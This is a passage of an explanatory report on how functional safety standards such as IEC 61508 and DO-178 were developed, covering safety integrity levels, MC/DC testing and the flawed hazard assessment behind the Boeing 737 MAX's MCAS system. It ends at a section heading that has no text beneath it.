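# How functional safety standards were built and what that process offers AI assurance

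## Safety functions, integrity levels and how standards bodies work

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs. It covers the interlock that stops a factory machine when someone opens its guard, the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant, an airliner's flight computers and a car's anti-lock brakes. Since the early 1980s, engineers, manufacturers and regulators have written standards that set out how to specify and build such systems and what evidence should persuade an outsider that they will work when needed. More recently, standards bodies and AI developers have tried to extend this approach to components whose behaviour comes from training on data, but specialists disagree about how much of it still applies.

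### The safety function

The general standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes international standards for electrical engineering. In a short guide to the standard, IEC (2004) explains functional safety using the example of an electric motor. When the motor's windings get too hot, a thermal sensor in them triggers a circuit that cuts the power before the motor overheats. This is functional safety because the protection works by detecting a condition and acting on it. Wrapping the windings in insulation that withstands high temperatures might protect against the same hazard, but it would not be functional safety because insulation does not respond to anything.

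A safety function is a defined action, such as cutting the power at a set temperature, that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there when a particular hazard arises. The safety-related system includes everything the action needs, from the sensor through the logic to the switch, and a human operator if somebody has to press a button.

Before design begins, engineers have to specify what a safety function must do and how reliably it must do it. IEC's guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, might show that once the cover has risen 5 millimetres, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. How reliably this must happen depends on how severe the injury could be (a bruise or an amputation) and how often workers lift the cover (many times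 a day or less than once a month).

Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, points out that an airbag does not fit this definition of a safety function. The airbag may save the driver, but the car is still wrecked, so nothing has returned to a safe state. Ladkin proposes treating it as an "honorary safety function" because it reduces the severity of the harm.

### Random and systematic failure

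Random hardware failures happen when parts wear out, such as when a relay sticks or a circuit board breaks down. Nobody can predict when a particular failure will happen, but with enough field data engineers can estimate how often such failures occur. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011) defines all other failures as systematic. These result from mistakes in the specification, design, software or maintenance, and the system will fail every time the circumstances that expose the mistake occur.

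Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, describes a case at a chemical plant in which a reactor's gas valve opened with no command from the program or the operators, a vent line ruptured and noxious gas escaped. The valve was in working order. Investigators eventually found that one ground connection was missing from a data terminal, so an output card was responding to messages meant for a different card. Component failure rates would not have predicted this fault, which had been present since the control system went into service six years earlier and was triggered only by a particular combination of plant states.

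Redundancy, the usual protection against random failure, does little against systematic failure. If one channel fails on 1 demand in 100, two independent channels will both fail on about 1 in 10,000. But if both run software written from the same wrong specification, they fail together. Designers can build the two channels with different technology or have different teams program them. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Technical Requirements for Safety-Related Systems* (2011) questions how far this helps with software, since most mistakes are in the specification, which both teams share. Testing is also limited, because nobody can try every combination of inputs to a computer, and software that follows a wrong specification will pass a test against it.

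Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. Brazendale, who worked there, reports that the primary cause was in the specification in 44% of them and in changes made after commissioning in 21%. Design and implementation accounted for 15%, operation and maintenance for another 15%, and installation for 6%. Brazendale says 34 incidents are too few for statistical significance, though studies of software errors had found a similar pattern.

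### The safety lifecycle

If most safety problems begin before the product is built, checking the finished product is too late. IEC 61508 therefore requires a safety lifecycle, a fixed sequence of 16 stages that runs from first concept to decommissioning. Ladkin illustrates the stages mostly with a car.

After defining the concept and the scope, engineers list the ways the car could fail dangerously. The list would include a wheel coming off at speed, but not an engine cutting out on starting. They turn the list into requirements, such as that the wheels must not work loose, and allocate each requirement to the parts it concerns, in this case the wheels, hubs and axles. Three planning stages follow, covering matters such as how often a mechanic must check the wheel nuts. The later stages are building the safety-related systems, installation, overall validation, operation and maintenance,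 modification, and disposal. A modification sends the project back to whichever earlier stage it affects.

IEC 61511, the version for chemical plants and refineries, adds some outside scrutiny. It requires an assessment team to confirm that the work was done properly before the hazards are present, which in practice means before the dangerous material goes in (IEC, 2003). At least one senior member of the team must come from outside the design project. Once the plant is running, the operator must also compare the actual rate of dangerous failures and number of demands on the safety system with what the designers assumed.

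Ladkin's main complaint about the lifecycle is that it has a single stage for hazard analysis, although new hazards appear at every step. For a level crossing, the early analysis will identify the hazard that a train approaches and the barrier stays up. Developers can't ask what happens if the cable between the train sensor and the processor is cut until there is a design, or whether the compiler has preserved the code's meaning until there is code. The standard requires further analysis when later decisions change the basis of earlier ones, but it gives developers little help in fitting the repeats into the sequence.

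### Three methods of hazard analysis

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design section by section and applies a list of guide words to what each section should do. The guide words listed by Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, include "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "other than", "early" and "late". For a pipe that feeds a reactor, the team would ask what could cause no flow, more flow or reverse flow, what would happen as a result, and what protection already exists.

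Failure modes and effects analysis starts from the components. Engineers list each part, write down each way it can fail (a valve can stick open, stick shut or leak) and trace the effect on the rest of the system. The method is thorough about single faults but weaker on combinations of faults and on harm that occurs when every part works as designed.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with the unwanted event, such as the rupture of a vessel, and works back to its causes, joining them with AND where all of them must occur and with OR where any one is enough. Given probabilities for the basic causes, the analyst can calculate the probability of the top event by multiplying at each AND and, if the events are rare, adding at each OR to get an approximate value. Multiplying is valid only if the causes are independent, so it doesn't work for failures of components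 that share a power supply.

All of this assumes that somebody can state what the system should do and what its parts are. HAZOP in particular looks for deviations from intended behaviour, so it can't be used unless somebody has defined that behaviour.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades the required reliability of a safety function in four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. For a function that has to act no more than about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard uses the probability of failure on demand. For one that acts more often or continuously, it uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

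| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which this cuts the risk | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

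The two scales roughly line up because a year has 8,760 hours, so 10⁻⁵ failures an hour is a little under one failure in ten years. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998) does not let anyone claim that a single system fails less often than the bottom of the SIL 4 range, which is 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour. For comparison, HSE assumes that a human operator in a well-designed control room will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten, and one time in a hundred at best.

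Suppose that the pressure in a vessel rises beyond what the vessel can stand once in 10 years, and that the owner can tolerate a rupture no more often than 5 × 10⁻⁵ times a year, or once in 20,000 years. The only protection is an automatic trip that opens a valve. Ruptures then happen as often as the pressure rises and the trip fails:

rupture frequency = demand rate × probability that the trip fails on demand

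The highest acceptable probability of failure is therefore 5 × 10⁻⁵ divided by 0.1, which is 5 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 2,000 demands. That falls between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the trip needs SIL 3. The other half of the specification might resemble an example in ABB's *SIL Methodology*, in which a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar.

SIL 3 is expensive, so the owner may prefer to add a mechanical relief valve. If the valve fails on 1 in 100 demands, independently of the trip, the trip is allowed to fail on 5 in 100 (5 × 10⁻²), and SIL 1 is enough.

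All of this depends on the tolerable frequency. An exercise in The Safety Critical Systems Handbook's *Answers to Examples* starts from a tolerable risk of death of 10⁻⁵ a year, assumes that one failure in ten kills someone, and so arrives at 10⁻⁴ failures a year. But IEC 61508 does not supply the starting figure. Brazendale calls the appropriate level of safety a legal issue outside the standard's scope, and the standard defines tolerable risk by reference to the "current values of society". Ladkin finds this definition nearly empty because it would make every country's roads safe. Germans kept driving while more than 5,000 people a year died on their roads, so by this definition German roads were safe.

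A separate calculation shows whether a trip meets its target. Some dangerous failures stay hidden until someone tests the equipment. If a single channel fails this way at a rate λ and is tested at intervals of T, its average probability of failure on demand is about λT/2. For a trip that fails once in 100 years and is tested every year, this is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 5 × 10⁻³, which is only SIL 2. Monthly tests reduce it to about 4 × 10⁻⁴, just inside the target for the vessel.

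That arithmetic covers only random hardware failure. Brazendale warns of "the numbers game", and the standard has further requirements at each level to guard against it. In the draft that the ILO Encyclopaedia summarises, a protection system built on complex parts such as microprocessors has to keep working with one fault present to reach SIL 3, however good its self-diagnosis. A single-channel computer would therefore not reach SIL 3, even with frequent testing. The standard addresses systematic failure by prescribing techniques graded by level. There is a long-running dispute over whether a SIL means anything as a number for software.

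### Who drafts the standards

The members of IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national committees or institutes, one for each country. They nominate experts to a working group, which writes the text. The national committees then receive it as a committee draft for comment, as a draft for vote (ISO calls it a draft international standard) and usually as a final draft for a yes-or-no vote. Approval requires two thirds of the votes of the countries participating in the committee, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. These stages can take years. IEC 61508 was going through the first two in July 1995, when national committees had until mid-November to comment, and Part 1 is dated December 1998. The second edition, from 2010, is still current, and the 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* gives early 2027 as the date for the third.

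In aviation, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe run committees in which people from aircraft makers, equipment suppliers, airlines and government agencies take part directly rather than through national delegations. These committees work by consensus. SAE International, an engineers' society that writes standards for both aircraft and cars, also has committee members from industry and government, who take part as individual engineers. Certification staff from the aviation authorities often attend meetings while the text is being drafted, which makes their agencies more likely to accept the result.

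### From voluntary standard to legal duty

Drafting bodies like IEC cannot make law, so their standards gain force in other ways. IEC describes its standards as recommendations, offers no mark of approval, and takes no responsibility for equipment declared to conform to them.

A regulator can use a standard to assess whether companies are complying with the law. British law requires employers to reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable", and HSE uses IEC 61508 to judge whether they have. For sites with major accident hazards, HSE's *Discipline guidance* tells inspectors to compare the measures on site with IEC 61511 or an equivalent, which may be the company's own standard. The 61508 Association's *Legacy Systems Basic Principles for Safety* (2009) says that owners of older plant need not replace equipment merely because a new standard has come out, but they should be able to show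 that their existing equipment is adequate in the light of the standard and the law.

Contracts are a second route and need no regulator. A plant owner writes the safety function and its SIL into the purchase order, which binds the supplier to deliver them. In ABB's division of labour, the owner identifies the hazards and sets the target, and the supplier makes its promise on the assumption that the owner got both right.

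The European Union has a more formal mechanism, the harmonised standard. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard under a particular law, a manufacturer who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may choose not to follow the standard, but must then demonstrate compliance themselves. For the machinery standard IEC 62061, IEC and its European counterpart CENELEC voted on the final draft in parallel. IEC published the new edition in March 2021, CENELEC's *EN IEC 62061* (2021) gave national bodies until 26 January 2022 to adopt it, and the citation followed in April 2022, according to the dates in Pilz's *Functional safety*. The finished text thus took thirteen months from publication to gain legal effect.

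British courts interpret "reasonably practicable" by weighing a risk against the cost and trouble of averting it, a test that dates from the 1949 judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. A published standard is evidence of what a competent firm could have done, so a company that ignored it would have to explain why after an accident. Ladkin advises developers to take even the lifecycle diagram literally and keep documents for every stage. Anyone who cannot produce them may be judged to have departed from the standard, which is a crime in a few countries in certain circumstances.

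## Airliner software: DO-178

Airliner makers had to satisfy regulators about software long before IEC 61508 appeared. Software went into airborne systems in the 1970s, and Watrous (2005) writes in *Software Specs* that by the end of that decade regulators needed guidance, acceptable to industry, for judging whether the software was airworthy. The result was DO-178, which RTCA has published in four versions since 1982. EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12.

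DO-178 covers only software and, unlike IEC 61508, sets no target failure rate. In *DO-178C*, Brosgol and Comar (2010) quote Gérard Ladier of Airbus, who explains that nobody can work out how many errors remain in a finished program, so assurance has to come from how people developed it. They also quote the computer scientist John Rushby, who put it less kindly: since engineers cannot demonstrate how well they have done, "we'll show how hard we've tried".

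### From DO-178 to DO-178B

RTCA's Special Committee 145 (SC-145) started work in May 1980. EUROCAE's Working Group 12 was drafting its own recommendations on software practice that year, and the two organisations then agreed on a common text (Elliott, 2011, *Object-oriented Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*). RTCA published it as DO-178 in January 1982. DO-178 classed software as critical, essential or non-essential, and collected best practices whose intent applicants for certification were supposed to meet. But it set no specific objectives and did not discuss the software development process, so applicants could not tell which documents the authorities would want to see.

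A new committee, SC-152, wrote DO-178A between 1983 and 1985 and added strict requirements for the development process and its documentation. Many companies were then producing avionics software for the first time. Elliott, a Boeing engineer, says that entire projects failed because applicants and certification authorities did not understand each other, and that authorities in different regions applied the text differently.

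SC-167 and Working Group 12 began again in 1989 and completely rewrote the document. DO-178B came out in December 1992. It introduced five software levels and tables listing the objectives for each level, and it strongly emphasized testing against requirements.

Some of the people who shaped DO-178 had products to sell. LDRA makes tools that test software and measure structural coverage, which is how much of a program's code the tests have exercised. LDRA's *DO-178C* describes the company's chief executive, Mike Hennell, as "instrumental" in the inclusion of several test measurement objectives, including those on structural coverage. This is marketing, so it is weak evidence of how much influence LDRA had, but it does show that a company selling coverage tools took part in writing the coverage objectives and advertised that it had.

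### From severity to objectives

Before anyone applies DO-178, engineers assess the aircraft as a whole and work out what would happen if each function failed. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* names ARP4754B, a set of guidelines from SAE International, as the guide to this step. Each piece of software gets a development assurance level based on the worst failure it could contribute to, and the level determines how many objectives the developers must meet. The DO-178B counts below come from Brosgol and Comar, and those for the current version, DO-178C, come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

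| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives, DO-178B | Objectives, DO-178C | Of these, with independence | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: prevents safe flight and landing | 66 | 71 | 33 | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 65 | 69 | 21 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major: discomfort, possibly injuries | 57 | 62 | 8 | Statements |
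| D | Minor: some inconvenience | 28 | 26 | 5 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Elliott's example of a Level C failure is a cabin fire system that releases its gas when there is no fire. At Level D, a navigation database might become unavailable and force a change of route.

"With independence" means that someone other than an item's author must check it. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, explains that this prevents one person's misreading of a requirement from ending up in both the design and the verification. For example, one person may write both the detailed requirements and the code if another writes the tests. Other published counts of the objectives that require independence are three lower than Rapita's at each level from A to D.

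The biggest step, from Level D to Level C, adds 36 objectives. At Level D, developers mainly have to show that the finished program meets its top-level requirements. At Level C, they also have to supply evidence about the detailed design and the source code. Level B adds seven more objectives. Level A adds only two, but requires more of the checking to be independent.

Rapita's table also gives a failure rate for each level, such as 10⁻⁹ or less for Level A. That figure is the regulators' target per flight hour for a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system, and nobody has to show that Level A software alone meets it.

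### One requirement from design to test

As an example, we use a simplified version of the software that raises an airliner's ground spoilers, the wing panels that cut lift after touchdown and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Raising them in flight could cause a crash, so we assume the software is Level A.

The system engineers give the software team a requirement that the spoilers rise after touchdown and never in the air. The team turns this into a high-level requirement, which describes what the program must do. If the pilot has armed the spoilers, the program must raise them when the landing gear is carrying weight or the wheels are spinning fast. A reviewer who did not write the high-level requirement checks that it is accurate and consistent, complies with the system requirement, and can be traced back to it.

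Designers then write low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, such as which sensors to read and what speed counts as fast. They may also add a requirement that no higher-level requirement calls for, such as ignoring any weight signal shorter than a tenth of a second to filter out noise. DO-178 calls this a derived requirement. Designers must send it back to the people assessing the aircraft's safety, because it could delay the spoilers on a short runway.

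The programmer's line of code might read:

if armed and (weight or spinning) then raise spoilers

Another reviewer checks the line against the low-level requirements, and the team records the links in both directions. Following them from requirement to code shows that nothing is missing. Following them from code to requirement shows that the program does nothing extra. (A trained neural network has no lines of logic to trace in this way, which is one of the difficulties with machine learning in aircraft.)

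Testers write test cases from the requirements, not the code. They include abnormal inputs, such as an impossible wheel speed, and run the tests on the type of computer that will fly. Then they measure which code the tests exercised. Brosgol and Comar list four explanations for code that never ran. If a requirement or a test is missing, the team writes it. If the code is dead, meaning it has no purpose and cannot run, the team removes it. If someone deactivated the code on purpose, perhaps because only another model of aircraft uses it, the team shows that it will not run.

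### Modified condition/decision coverage

The spoiler line is a decision with three true-or-false conditions, which gives eight possible combinations. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once, and a single test that raises the spoilers would do that. Decision coverage requires the whole decision to come out both true and false, which takes two tests.

Suppose the programmer typed "and" where the requirement has "or". A test with all three conditions true and another with all three false would achieve decision coverage. But the program would give the right answer both times, so the error would go undetected.

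Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which Level A requires, is harder to satisfy. The tests also have to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough here:

| Test | Armed | Weight on gear | Wheels spinning | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
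| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot has armed the spoilers, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight on the gear, and tests 3 and 4 only in the wheels. The two tests in each pair have different outcomes. Test 1 would also expose the mistyped "and", because the faulty program would leave the spoilers down.

A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests, so ten conditions could take as few as 11, compared with the 1,024 needed to test every combination.

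Much of the early published work on MC/DC came from companies that had to comply with it. Chilenski and Miller, who wrote *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (1994), worked at Boeing and Rockwell's avionics business. Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, report an industry survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. Hayhurst and Veerhusen thought a shortage of information was partly to blame, and they tried to supply some in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001), written with co-authors from Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator.

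Elliott objects that MC/DC is a technique listed as if it were an objective, which leaves no room for another way of reaching the same end. Pothon observes that people spend far more time discussing how to apply MC/DC than whether it helps to find errors.

DO-178C kept MC/DC but relaxed its definition. The old definition required tests to change one condition while holding the others fixed, which no test can do for a variable that appears twice in the same decision. The new definition allows the other conditions to change as long as they do not affect the result. Regulators had already been accepting this in practice.

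### The dispute over DO-178C

In the autumn of 2004 RTCA asked a group of American and European specialists whether DO-178B needed an update, and after three days they agreed that it did. Programmers had moved on to object-oriented languages, which organise a program around types of data rather than functions, and to models from which a tool can generate code. DO-178B gave little guidance on either, so the FAA had to judge such projects case by case. SC-205 and EUROCAE's Working Group 71 first met in March 2005 and planned to deliver DO-178C in 2008, but they did not finish until November 2011.

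Anyone could attend the meetings. Brosgol and Comar, whose employer, AdaCore, sells programming tools and took part, report that about 110 people attended regularly in 2009, half from the United States and half from Europe. Some plenary meetings had more than 200 participants. They came mainly from aircraft and avionics companies (Boeing, Airbus, Honeywell, Thales), government agencies including the FAA, NASA and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and tool vendors such as LDRA. A text needed "almost-unanimity" to pass.

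The most basic disagreement surfaced within weeks. In April 2005 Michael Holloway of NASA wrote to the committee's email forum that DO-178B was mostly a prescriptive standard, and that such standards were getting harder to justify on technical grounds. He wanted a goal-based standard, which would require developers to argue that their system was safe instead of completing prescribed processes. Martyn Thomas of Praxis, a British software company, agreed that August, writing that the relationship between a development process and the properties of the resulting system was "simply too weak" to justify confidence. Thomas wanted certification to depend on mathematical reasoning about the system itself.

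The committee decided on what Brosgol and Comar call "minor surgery". Its members reasoned that DO-178B worked, since no one had died in commercial aviation because of software certified to Level A. They also thought experience with goal-based standards had been mixed. Safety cases, the structured arguments that such standards require, tended to treat hazards one at a time, although most accidents have several causes. Pothon says the aim was to update the standard "without raising the bar".

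The safety record was a good reason not to discard DO-178B, although that record predates the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. But nobody could tell from the record which of the standard's 66 objectives had contributed to safety. In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway accepts that the empirical evidence for DO-178B's success is strong, but points out that nobody can reliably predict whether that success will continue without knowing the reasons for it.

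Object-oriented programming caused the longest delays that Elliott describes. The subgroup responsible for it expected to tidy up an existing handbook but made little progress for two years. It then abandoned the handbook and started again with new members. Three compiler specialists rewrote the text around the rule that any guarantee that holds for a type must also hold for its subtypes.

Elliott illustrates the rule with a speed controller. The parent type guarantees that the speed is not zero after a command to increase it. Another part of the program relies on this guarantee when it calculates the time remaining by dividing distance by speed. A programmer then writes a new subtype that manages the speed by itself and ignores the command. The speed stays at zero, so the program divides by zero and fails. Each piece of code may look reasonable to a reviewer who reads it in isolation.

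The committee approved most of this text in October 2009, but some members were still attacking it a year later at what was supposed to be the last meeting.

### Supplements for models, proofs and tools

SC-205 put the new techniques into separate supplements. Each supplement adds, changes or removes objectives when a developer uses its technique. DO-331 covers models, DO-332 covers object-oriented programming, and DO-333 covers formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program has a certain property. RTCA can add supplements without revising the main text.

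Formal methods gained the most in status. DO-178B treated them only as an "alternative" method, which Johnson's *Software Development* attributes to "inadequate maturity". DO-333 lets a proof replace some reviews and tests if the method is sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it might not. Developers still have to test on the real computer, because a proof about source code does not cover the hardware.

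The main danger in model-based development is that the model becomes its own specification. DO-331 therefore requires developers to derive the model from a set of requirements above it, so that they can check the model against those requirements.

Tools have their own document, DO-330, because a faulty tool can undermine the evidence. How strictly a tool must be qualified depends on what it could do wrong. A code generator whose output nobody checks could insert an error into the aircraft's software, so for Level A software it must meet the top tool qualification level, TQL-1. A tool that checks code against a style standard can only miss an error, and needs TQL-5. SC-205 added an intermediate case for tools whose results developers use to justify skipping another check. If a team uses a proof tool to check its source code and therefore reduces its robustness testing, the tool needs TQL-4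 at Levels A and B.

### An acceptable means, but not the only one

The FAA recognizes DO-178 through an advisory circular, AC 20-115, which it reissues for new versions. The current edition, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), describes DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software complies with the airworthiness regulations. The circular is not mandatory, but an applicant who uses it must follow it in all applicable respects, which includes meeting every objective for the software's level. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* gives DO-178C the same status in Europe.

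Anybody may propose an alternative to DO-178 but must then persuade the regulator that it is good enough, as with a harmonised standard in the European Union. Few seem to have tried, since Holloway describes DO-178B as having been the primary means of approval for about two decades.

The FAA approves software only as part of a particular product, such as an aircraft or engine. The applicant submits a plan at the start and a summary of the completed work at the end, and keeps the rest of the evidence available for review by the FAA or by engineers acting on its behalf.

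Old versions of the standard stay in use for a long time. The FAA did not recognise DO-178C until July 2013, more than eight years after SC-205 first met. A company may still use its DO-178B processes for new software, though it cannot then claim to have satisfied DO-178C. The processes must have no known deficiencies, have already produced certified software at the same level or higher, and not have changed significantly.

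### Explicate '78: writing out the missing argument

SC-205 was instructed to write down the reason for every objective. Pothon reports that the committee meant to do this early, to help settle its arguments, but the text came too late for that. It went into a supporting document, DO-248C, and often did not explain why a group of objectives was enough.

In September 2012 NASA and the FAA started a project called Explicate '78 to reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178. Holloway, who had lost the argument in 2005, led the work with a NASA colleague. In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) wrote the result as an assurance case, which is a safety case extended to other properties such as correctness. They kept to the words of the standard wherever they could, avoided guessing at reasons it did not give, and did not judge the case until they had finished writing it.

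For Level D, the main argument concludes that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. This depends on the high-level requirements properly reflecting the system requirements, and on the program running on the aircraft's computer satisfying those high-level requirements. A second argument, for confidence in the evidence, draws on planning, the adequacy of the testing, configuration management (keeping track of versions), quality assurance and dealings with the regulator. The extra work in going from Level B to Level A supports only this confidence argument. In an interim count, Holloway assigned 21 of the 71 Level A objectives to the main argument, 36 to confidence and 14 to background.

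The main argument starts from evidence that the software is correct and ends with a conclusion that it is safe. Holloway and Graydon point out that this step is not valid in general, because a program can faithfully carry out a dangerous requirement. It is valid under DO-178C only on certain assumptions about work done elsewhere:

- The system requirements given to the software team include everything needed for safety.
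- Engineers have assigned the software to the right level.
- Safety assessors examine every derived requirement that the software team sends back.

An accident that Elliott cites as an example of a Level B failure shows how requirements can be flawed. In 1993 Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus A320, ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw, and two people died. The requirements allowed the spoilers to rise only when both main landing gear legs carried weight or the wheels were turning fast. The aircraft touched down on one leg with its wheels aquaplaning, so neither condition was met for about nine seconds, and the software followed its requirements and kept the spoilers down.

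Holloway and Graydon doubt that the separation between safety assessment and software development can last as software takes over more functions and becomes more interconnected with the rest of the aircraft. They also warn that DO-178C would work poorly by itself in industries where software developers write their own requirements.

The evidence is another weak point, because the argument assumes that all the documents are complete, consistent and unambiguous, and DO-178C does not always require anyone to demonstrate this. For instance, no objective directly requires developers to show that the high-level requirements are complete.

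The project often could not find a reason why a set of objectives was sufficient, and had to write, in effect, that meeting them is enough because the standard treats it as enough. Asking the drafters would not have filled these gaps, because SC-205's members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but disagreed about why, and even more about why an objective belonged at one level and not another. Holloway and Graydon suspect that this disagreement helps explain why applicants find that different assessors ask for different things.

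They found the overall argument reasonable in the abstract, but concluded that nobody can tell whether the supporting arguments are adequate without details of an actual project. They also thought it feasible to replace the objectives with an approach built on explicit arguments. The FAA was already working on one, a minimal set of "overarching properties" that applicants could demonstrate instead of following DO-178C.

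## The Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard assessment that was wrong

DO-178 depends on the engineers who assess the whole aircraft to give the software team safe requirements and the right severity rating. On the Boeing 737 MAX they got both wrong. A Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights a false sensor reading triggered a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

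### What MCAS did

The MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, is a 737 with larger engines. The new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was high. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the Lion Air crash, gives two reasons for adding MCAS. The controls must not get lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, and Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots would need no simulator training.

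MCAS could activate only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, the flight control computer tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with the trim switches on the control wheel, but if the angle of attack reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS acted again. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts nose-down trim, but Boeing had designed this cutout not to work while MCAS was operating.

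The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one of them on each flight, so one false reading was enough to trigger it.

### How the failure came to be rated "major"

In late 2012 Boeing carried out a functional hazard assessment of MCAS, the step that assigns the severity ratings. One hazard was that the system would move the stabiliser when it should not, by the full 0.6 degrees that MCAS was then allowed. After trying this with pilots in an engineering simulator, Boeing rated the hazard "major" in normal flight, meaning it might reduce control or add to the crew's workload.

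The rating depended on what pilots would do. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigation agency, lists four assumptions:

- Pilots would readily recognise the movement and could override it with the normal controls.
- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately trim away any heavy force on the control column.
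- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

The timing also came from the FAA. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the work of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. It describes FAA guidance that allows one second for a pilot to notice a failure and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so before the pilot responded it would move:

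0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds = 1.08 degrees

Boeing assumed that a pilot could easily overcome this. The panel found no study that supported the four-second response time. The guidance was written for test pilots, who know which failure is coming, and the three-second figure dates from a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer to respond even when they expected the event.

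The rating affected the design because it set how often the failure was allowed to happen. A major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a hazardous one up to once in 10 million. Boeing had recorded 25 stall warnings, mostly caused by angle-of-attack faults, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s, or about one in 10 million hours, so a single sensor easily met the limit for a major failure. KNKT estimated a worse rate for the MAX, one sensor failure in a million hours, which would have missed the limit for a hazardous failure by a factor of ten. That estimate is very uncertain because it comes from a single failure, but KNKT also notes that meeting the hazardous limit generally takes two sensors.

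Because the hazard was rated major, Boeing also did not have to carry out a failure modes and effects analysis or build a fault tree. The failure modes and effects analysis would have required someone to ask what MCAS would do if its sensor gave a false reading.

Boeing rated the failure hazardous outside the normal range of flight conditions. To meet the target probability of one in 10 million, it multiplied the probability of the failure by a 1-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions, so the system itself had to achieve only one in 10,000. JATR objected that this was not standard practice and that the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests.

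### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Flight tests showed that the MAX needed more help near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees per activation there. The stabiliser can move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two activations without correction could move it to its limit.

The change made the assumption about pilots much more important. Under the old limit, MCAS would have stopped by itself after about 2.2 seconds, before Boeing expected a pilot to react. Under the new limit, it could run for about nine seconds unless the pilot intervened. The first activations on the two accident flights lasted ten and nine seconds.

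Boeing reviewed the hazard assessment after the change and kept the rating, reasoning that the worst case was still at high speed, where the limit had barely changed. KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether Boeing tried the full 2.5 degrees in the simulator. It repeats Boeing's account that pilots did so and that the result was rated minor, but elsewhere finds that no simulator test went that far.

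Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations and decided that several were no worse than one because the crew would trim the aircraft fully after each. JATR found no documented safety analysis of the MCAS software after the revision that covered only high speeds, although two more revisions followed before certification.

### What the crews faced

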